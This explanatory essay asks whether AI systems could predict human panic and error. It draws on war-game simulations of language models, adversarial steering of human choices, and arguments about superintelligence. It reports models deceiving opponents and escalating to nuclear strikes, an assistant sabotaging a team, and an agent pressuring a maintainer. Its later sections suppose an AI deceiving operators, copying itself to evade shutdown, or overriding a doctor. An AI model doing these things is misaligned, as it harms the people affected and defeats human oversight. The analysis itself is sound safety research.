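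On each turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a signal, which declared its intended action, and an actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so each model had to make its forecast before seeing the opponent's move. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with tactical nuclear strikes starting at 450, but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

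| Forecaster (Payne) | Average error | Average tendency | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne's main text reports the average errors for games without a deadline, but the appendix presents them as figures for the whole tournament. The errors are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are very uneven. A model that predicted limited sanctions would be only 60 points out if the opponent launched a full-scale invasion, and a forecast of diplomatic protests would count as within 50 points if the opponent sent troops across the border. Near the top of the scale, mistaking a threat against cities for a final warning, the neighbouring step, is a 100-point error.

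Payne calls the models generally accurate, but doesn't compare them with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. In a long game between cautious players, that rule might do very well. The models also rated their confidence in each forecast as high, medium or low. Payne doesn't report how often the forecasts at each level were right, so the study doesn't show whether the models' confidence was well calibrated.

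The worst errors came in games with a deadline. Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against its rivals when there was no deadline, but it won six out of eight when there was one, often through a sudden escalation that its opponent didn't predict.

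| Game and forecaster | Forecast of GPT-5.2's action | What GPT-5.2 chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 (Claude) | Nuclear test as a demonstration (250) | Nuclear threat against cities (850) | 850 |
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 (Claude) | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) | 450 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 (Gemini) | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | 1,000 |
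| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 (Gemini) | Nuclear threat against forces (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | 1,000 |

The last two attacks became full nuclear war by accident. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, to represent a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. No forecaster could have known when this would happen. But the accidents account for only 275 of the 900 points of error in the regime survival game and 50 of the 650 in the first-strike game, so Gemini would still have been badly wrong without them.

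The forecasters had most of the information they needed. In the first-strike game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still forecast another threat. In the standoff, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Both models relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved when it still had time to recover. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-5.2 would reason ideally might have done better. In the resource race, the loser got nothing and GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, so it had little to lose within the game from a huge risk. Past behaviour is a poor guide when incentives have just changed, and an AI that has watched a patient operator for months could misjudge her in the same way when she faces a deadline.

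The deadline may not explain every attack, because Payne set deadlines only in certain scenarios. The games without one were about reassuring allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. GPT-5.2 attacked on turn 5, ten turns before the deadline, so those instructions are at least as likely a cause as the deadline. In the regime survival scenario, he told the models that all options must be considered. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, but he thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the time limit the more likely explanation. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show which explanation is right.

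The largest limitation for predicting people is that every opponent was a language model, which could not be tired or frightened. The models behaved very differently from real leaders. In 21 games, none chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, whereas Khrushchev agreed within two weeks to remove his missiles during the Cuban missile crisis. The models also used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A system that learned to forecast from these games would greatly overestimate how much people escalate and never predict that anyone would back down.

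### Pretended irrationality and projection

A leader can gain from seeming irrational. The economist Thomas Schelling described how a threat that no sensible person would carry out may still work if the other side isn't sure it is dealing with a sensible person. Even a small doubt about the leader's sanity can be enough. Suppose an opponent would lose 10 units by giving way and 200 in a war. It should give way once it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the leader would start a war if it held firm, because 5 percent of 200 is 10.

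A leader who pretends to be erratic makes forecasting harder, because she will imitate a truly erratic leader whenever doing so carries little risk. A wild speech or a cancelled meeting is therefore weak evidence of whether she is pretending. The two kinds of leader behave differently only when acting wildly would be very dangerous, and by then a wrong forecast may be disastrous. Suppose a forecaster thinks she is equally likely to be pretending or truly erratic, and that in such a crisis a pretender would attack 5 percent of the time and an erratic leader 40 percent. His best forecast is a 22.5 percent chance of attack, which is too high if she is pretending and too low if she is erratic.

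Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." After an accident made it look reckless, it planned to exploit that impression too. But Gemini was partly following Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, its opponents trusted it least, and it won just four of its twelve games against the other models. Payne writes that opponents struggled to predict Gemini, but the published errors are grouped by forecaster, so they don't show how much harder Gemini was to predict than the other models.

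A forecaster can also go wrong through projection, or assuming that others reason as it does. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when it chose actions between 200 and 500 on the scale, it went beyond its announcement 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as though Claude had meant to keep its word and failed. Payne sees this as projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and didn't consider that Claude might be deceiving it. Projection would also help explain why GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low by an average of 43 points.

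Another possible explanation is that post-training made GPT-5.2 less likely to write forecasts of nuclear attack, whatever it actually predicted. If projection were the cause, its forecasts should have become more aggressive when its own behaviour did. Comparing games with and without deadlines could test this, but Payne doesn't report forecast errors separately for the two. Projection would matter more with a human opponent, because another language model is likely to reason more like GPT-5.2 than a person under stress does.

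All three models also treated each other's accidental escalations as deliberate. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the model responsible that its action had been unintended, but no model ever passed this on to its opponent. As Jervis argued, governments also tend to mistake accidents for deliberate acts, so a language model advising one might reinforce the error.

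### A comparison with human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a war game in teams, responding to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They also had OpenAI models simulate the teams' decisions. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed considerably in the specific actions they chose. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and they varied with the scenario. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated experts agreed with one another far too readily.

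The researchers also varied how the players were described to the models, but calling them pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In the simulated office fire, a few adjectives determined almost everything an agent did. A character description can therefore have far too much influence on a model's output or almost none, and only a comparison with real people can show how much it should have.

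The models in the war game are now old, and the experts were calm professionals who knew that no one would die. The study also compared the models' decisions with the experts', so it measured how closely the models could imitate the experts, not how well they could forecast an opponent. Still, it had a human baseline, which Payne's tournament and the evacuation simulations lack.

Researchers can also watch an AI agent try to influence someone, but the outcome alone doesn't show how accurately the agent predicted the person's response. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressured a software maintainer, who refused. The agent might have expected him to give in, or it might have estimated the chance at 10 percent and tried anyway because it had nothing to lose by asking. To measure the accuracy of its predictions, researchers would need to have the agent state the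 probability before sending the message, then repeat the test with enough people to see how often they gave in.

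## Whether a superintelligence would model human weakness and get it right

Researchers can score the forecasts of today's AI systems, but nobody can yet score those of a superintelligence. The claim that one would foresee human panic and confusion therefore rests on an argument, which has three premises:

1. Predicting how people fail helps with many goals, so a superintelligence would try to do it.
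2. A superintelligence could learn what it needs to know about people.
3. It would correct any bias in its predictions that a human could name.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence would model human weakness, and nobody could say in advance which way its predictions would err. But each could be false on its own. A system might have little use for predicting panic, or lack the data, or have good data and still remain biased.

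### Why a system would model human failure

A system with almost any goal has to deal with people who can help it, get in its way or switch it off. Arbital notes that an AI able to model other agents could work out that its programmers may later become obstacles. It could plan around them better if it knew when they were likely to hurry, forget or give in. The same knowledge would help a building's evacuation system get everyone out alive.

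In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed that a model of people's choices can be enough to steer them. They trained a small neural network on people's choices in simple computer tasks until it could predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to push that network towards a target, because training it on people would have taken far too long. They tested the adversary on new volunteers.

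The adversary steered people as intended in all three tasks. In one, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary decided when each square would give a small reward. It had to make the same number of rewards available on both squares, yet people chose the square it was steering them toward 70 percent of the time. In another, people were told to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and people made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

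In the third task, people decided how much money to entrust to a partner, played by the adversary. The researchers trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' earnings. The first version earned more, and the second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings. The same method thus served two opposite goals, which matches the first premise.

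A good model of people made the adversary much more effective. In simulations of the task with two squares, the adversary trained on human choices got the simulated people to pick its target 76 percent of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm succeeded 58 percent of the time with the same simulated people, where 50 percent would mean no influence.

In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant behaved normally for 10 rounds of a team task, then tried to lower the team's score for 15 more. It lowered scores significantly when it used a model learned from data. When it used a model that researchers had built from psychological theory, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Only 25 teams took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

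All these people were calm and played for small stakes. A program that shifts people's average behavior over a hundred small choices may still be unable to bring about a single important one, such as an operator's decision to approve a request.

### Plans that need little prediction

A planner may not need to predict people if it can find an action that works however they react. The chess engine Stockfish does something close to this. It looks for moves that still work against the best replies it can find, so it can beat a nervous opponent without predicting his blunders.

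A second way to avoid prediction is to act, watch what happens and adjust. A skilled pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but she can keep it in play by responding each time it comes near the flippers.

The value of a forecast depends on whether such alternatives exist:

value of a forecast = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

A system should make the forecast only if this value outweighs the resources the forecast would use. Suppose the office has one large fan that can clear the smoke from either corridor. All 100 workers will follow whoever moves first, and that person has a 70 percent chance of going to the far door. If the fan is clearing the wrong corridor, each worker spends an extra minute in smoke, for a total of 100 minutes.

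Without a forecast, the system should point the fan at the far corridor, and its expected loss is 30 minutes. Suppose it can make a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, whichever way the crowd is going to go. Following that forecast lowers its expected loss to 10 minutes, so the forecast is worth 20 minutes.

The forecast is worth much less if the fan can also run at half power in both corridors, which loses 15 minutes wherever people go. The system then uses full power only when the forecast is "far door", because that forecast is correct 95 percent of the time. A "near exit" forecast is correct only 79 percent of the time, so splitting the fan is safer. The expected loss is 8.1 minutes, and the forecast is worth 6.9 minutes.

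Finally, suppose the system can wait to see which way the first worker goes before it switches on the fan, but the delay loses 5 minutes.

| Options available | Expected loss without a forecast | Expected loss with a 90 percent forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power in one corridor | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, or half power in both | 15 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| The same, or wait and see | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

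If making the forecast delayed the fan enough to add 12 minutes of smoke, the system should make it only in the first case. Even a perfect forecast would save at most 5 minutes of smoke if the system could wait and see.

Waiting works only if the system can see how people react and correct its mistakes in time. If an operator panics and shuts the system down, it can't adjust. Forecasts are therefore most useful before a single irreversible decision, and people often make such decisions under stress.

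A cautious plan can also do badly against people who learn. In the experiments reported in *Security under Uncertainty*, people defended against simulated attackers. They found it easy to exploit attackers that used a minimax strategy, which limits the worst possible loss. The researchers suggest that attackers would do better by adapting to the defenders' behaviour.

These alternatives reduce the detail a system needs in its model of people, but they don't give it a reason to do without one. A superintelligence might be able to make a rough forecast with almost no effort, and information that takes no effort to get can't make an ideal reasoner's plan worse on average. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a superintelligence would model human failure as closely as its plans required.

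### Persuasion without detailed prediction

An AI's success in influencing people is weak evidence that it can predict them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, mostly about British policy issues. The experiments measured how far people's agreement with a position moved on a 100-point scale.

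The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for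 75 percent.

Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI systems to rely on providing information, whoever they were talking to. One explanation the researchers consider is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one that a particular person finds convincing. If so, an AI that can make 37 claims doesn't need to predict which will work.

In the last experiment, people could donate part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the policy experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

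The study doesn't show that the AI systems were unable to predict their listeners. The researchers didn't ask them to forecast how much anyone's views would change, and the systems could read each reply and adapt to it. The participants also had time to read. People in an emergency wouldn't have time to read 294 words, so an AI trying to influence them would have to choose a few words well, and would need a more accurate model of them to do so.

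A technique can influence people even when it was designed for something else. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to images, computed to mislead machine vision, also shifted people's judgements of what the images showed, though much less than they affected the machines.

### Learning about frightened people

The second premise is easy to accept where data are plentiful. For *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (2020), Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi collected 168,386 decisions from studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's moves better than earlier methods.

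Researchers don't have hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions by people in burning buildings. Even practical research on stress often shows only that it matters. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on attacks that deceive people into giving away access, concludes that stress and a heavy workload make people more vulnerable, while knowledge of the subject makes them less so. All 15 of its insights are qualitative, and most of the research it covers examined one factor at a time. A system that learned everything in this literature would know that a stressed clerk is easier to fool than a relaxed one, but not whether the chance of fooling the stressed clerk was 5 percent or 50, or how much the clerk's training offset the stress.

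Planning makes the shortage of data worse. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary can push people into situations that were missing from the model's training data, where its predictions will be poor. A planner also tends to choose the actions whose effects it overestimates. Suppose a system considers 1,000 messages to an operator, each with a true 20 percent chance of success, and its estimates vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It will typically estimate that the best-looking message has about a 52 percent chance of success instead of 20 percent.

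A superintelligence could fill these gaps by learning from emergency calls, security cameras, phone locations and heart-rate monitors as well as from text. It could also run tests, such as sending staff a mildly urgent message and timing their replies, and a hostile system could do this without ethical approval. Misleading text is less of a problem than missing data, because a superintelligence could compare disaster films with disaster research and work out why they disagree.

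The second premise is therefore plausible for common emergencies and the average behaviour of groups. It is weaker for terror, which instruments have rarely recorded. No amount of learning would remove the uncertainty caused by chaos in the brain or by unprecedented events.

### Systems designed without models of people

A superintelligence might also know little about people because its developers designed it that way. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommended more research on such designs in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean any model of what people want, approve of or do, including one that a system learns from people's feedback.

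Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI knows what its human checkers approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and human experts inspect the plan. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also knows what experts approve of, it may have found a plan that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

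Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all candidate plans are good and experts approve 90 percent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 percent of the bad ones, an approved plan has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the AI has learned what pleases the experts and they approve 60 percent of the bad ones, that chance falls to 60 percent.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. If a programming error reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving AI, the AI might become averse to solving puzzles. The same error in an AI with a detailed model of human preferences could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. They add that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small fault could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

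The main objection to avoiding human models is that AI systems would perform much worse without them. People want only a tiny fraction of what a powerful system could do, and each yes-or-no fact about their wishes halves the possibilities. Ten such facts leave about one possibility in a thousand. The most useful system would be the one that learned the most of these facts, and in doing so it would come to understand people well. Developers who avoided human models would also have to trust their rivals to do the same, or be so far ahead that their rivals' choices didn't matter.

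Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to make good use of a system without human models, and that even a transport problem contains information about people, because people will ride the trains. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers train today's language models on human text, so the second premise will probably hold unless they deliberately change direction.

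### Epistemic efficiency

Even a system with excellent data might keep making the same mistake. The third premise is that a superintelligence wouldn't, at least if humans could point it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, developed this idea and called it epistemic efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if you can't predict any directional bias in its estimates.

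Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but we shouldn't expect it to overestimate by 10 percent. If some line of reasoning led us to expect that, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate.

In symbols, an efficient forecaster satisfies

E(outcome − forecast | what you know) = 0

which means that, across all the cases that look alike to you, its errors average out to zero. This is stricter than calibration. The forecaster who gave every office worker a 70 percent chance of taking the far door was calibrated, but her forecasts were not efficient relative to a colleague with the drill records, who could tell which of them were too high.

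The main analogy is with share prices. According to Arbital, no one can reliably predict 10 percent changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month. Prices do change by that much, and sharp corrections show that they were sometimes wrong. But if people could foresee a rise, they would buy now, and the price would rise at once.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* makes a similar point about actions using chess. Someone playing a 1985 chess program might notice that it moved its queen too often. An ordinary player can't find such a quirk in a 2015 program, and if a move looks bad to him, he should conclude that he has missed something. A grandmaster with hours to think might still find a real mistake, so a program is efficient only relative to a particular observer.

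The market analogy is limited because accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains that large companies are inefficient even though their share prices are efficient. A company's share price often rises when the company drops a policy that many traders had known for years was a mistake. The traders could allow for the mistake in the price but couldn't correct it. An AI could likewise predict people's behavior correctly without acting on the prediction, as language models do when they answer questions about people correctly and then fail to use the answers.

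### The proof sketch and its gaps

A commenter on Arbital's page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It makes two assumptions:

- An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
- A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose a human can predict one of those errors. By the second assumption, the superintelligence can predict it too, so it knows that it is biased. This contradicts the first assumption, so a human can't predict any of those errors.

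The second assumption is true by definition only if a superintelligence has to beat every human at every cognitive task. The looser definition requires this for only nearly all cognitive work, so predicting frightened people could be an exception.

Being better at a task also doesn't mean being better every time. An experienced doctor may miss a diagnosis that her student gets right. A superintelligence would need to know everything relevant that any human knows to rule out every error that a human could foresee. For example, a cleaner who saw last night that the near exit was chained shut can predict that a system without this information will overestimate how many people get out that way. Share prices have the same weakness, since a company's managers may know something that investors don't.

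It is doubtful that current AI systems would correct a known bias. Post-training can distort a language model's predictions of people even when the model seems to retain better knowledge. A superintelligence might also have good reason to leave some biases in place, if finding and correcting them took more computing power than the improvement was worth.

Despite these gaps, the conclusion is still plausible for large, well-known biases. People have written at length about the human tendencies to overestimate how rational others are and to overrate whichever plan looks best. A system that could outthink everyone at everything else would presumably have read that work and checked its own forecasts for both errors. The proof is least convincing for private knowledge and for biases too small to be worth correcting.

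### What efficiency does and does not imply

If a superintelligence is efficient at predicting people, no safety plan should depend on knowing which way its predictions will be wrong. If a team planned to surprise the system by behaving erratically, hoping that it expected calm, sensible operators, the system could anticipate the plan for the same reasons that the team thought of it. Another commenter on the page notes that an efficient agent would already have avoided the mistake that machines in films make when they fail to understand love or self-sacrifice. It would be equally unsafe to assume that the system will overestimate panic because it has learned from disaster films.

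Efficient forecasts can still have large errors. Suppose a superintelligence forecasts that 70 percent of the staff will take the far door in each of four similar fires, and the actual shares are 55, 85, 60 and 80 percent. Its errors average zero, but its forecasts are off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. They would still be efficient if nobody could have predicted which ones would be too high.

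Efficiency also doesn't imply certainty about individuals. Even a superintelligence, if it knew only the 70 percent figure, would name the wrong door for about 30 percent of the workers, and we couldn't predict which ones.

A superintelligence would have to estimate human choices, though Arbital's time-machine metaphor can give the impression that it would foresee them exactly. Arbital suggests imagining an efficient agent as a time machine that looks ahead to the results of every possible action and then chooses the one that best serves its goal. The metaphor is meant to stop people from imagining that they could talk such an agent out of its plans. The page warns that a time machine would be more powerful than any real superintelligence because it could, for example, instantly find the key to a strong code. It could also see which door a hesitating worker would choose.

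Human observers can nevertheless predict some things about such a system. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes predicting from steering. We can't predict the chess engine Stockfish's moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. Similarly, a superintelligence might be confident of getting an operator's approval without knowing which objection she will raise first. It would need to steer her well enough to get that approval, and it could adjust as she answered.

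### When efficiency is more than an argument needs

Another commenter on Arbital's page objects that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. The commenter argues that being smarter than humans in every way is enough to produce many of the effects people discuss, but that hardly any of them require it. The commenter also thinks that assuming such an agent makes the safety problem easier, and as a first step would assume only that a system is efficient relative to an average college graduate. A reply defends the concept as a compact way to explain why a powerful AI wouldn't make mistakes that are obvious to us, but concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

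The evidence on influence supports the objection. The network that Dezfouli and colleagues used to model people had no more than ten internal units, yet the adversary trained on it could still steer people's choices. The AI systems that beat the debaters were commercial language models. Anyone arguing that an AI could manipulate its operators can cite results like these without assuming that the AI makes no predictable errors.

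The claim that no trick based on a known blind spot could ever work on a superintelligence does depend on the stronger assumption of efficiency. So does the hope that a superintelligence would understand people too well to start a conflict through a misunderstanding. That hope also requires the system to want to avoid the conflict, which efficiency does not guarantee.

### Uneven abilities

The third premise doesn't apply to a system that is brilliant at some things but poor at predicting people. A commenter on Arbital's page about advanced agents observes that the site's descriptions of hard safety problems often involve agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

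Such a system could still be powerful. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a toy model in which an agent's power is the product of its scores on three kinds of intelligence. A balanced agent with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000. A lopsided agent that takes the same effort to build, with scores of 100, 5 and 5, has a power of 2,500. If one of its weak scores is for understanding people, halving that score would reduce its power to 1,250, which is still more than the balanced agent has. The scores and the equal effort are assumptions, but the model shows why developers might build a lopsided system first. They can check a proof or a computer program quickly and repeatedly, but they can rarely check a forecast about people in danger.

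Humans may be able to correctly identify such a system's biases. Its overseers might then predict when it would misjudge them, or correct its model of them. But the system's errors could also do harm in at least three ways.

An AI that misjudges how people will react may attempt a plan that a better forecaster would reject. Suppose a system would gain 10 units from deceiving its operators successfully and lose 20 if they caught it. Trying has a positive expected value only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If the real chance is 20 percent, the expected value is −14, and an accurate system would not try. A system that wrongly puts the chance at 90 percent expects to gain 7 and goes ahead. The operators will probably stop it, but by then it may have done lasting damage, such as deleting records or disabling an alarm.

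Poor prediction can also lead to needless escalation. Suppose an engineer sees a strange log entry, panics and cuts off the system's network access. If the system mistakes this for the first step of a deliberate plan to destroy it, it may try to copy itself elsewhere, which gives the engineer a real reason for alarm. The language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises similarly mistook each other's accidents for deliberate moves.

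A well-meaning AI can do harm by overestimating how often people will fail. In *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue*, doctors said fatigue affected their emergency decisions less than some other decisions, because emergencies are hard to ignore and follow clear procedures. Their accounts describe how resilient they felt, which may differ from how well they performed. But the study also cites research on stroke alerts that found no link between likely fatigue and either diagnostic accuracy or how often patients received clot-dissolving drugs.

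An AI that knew only that tired people make mistakes might take over from a doctor at the end of a long shift, just as an emergency began. If it expected her to be wrong 20 percent of the time and was itself wrong 10 percent of the time, taking over would seem to halve the errors. But if she was really wrong only 5 percent of the time, taking over would double them.
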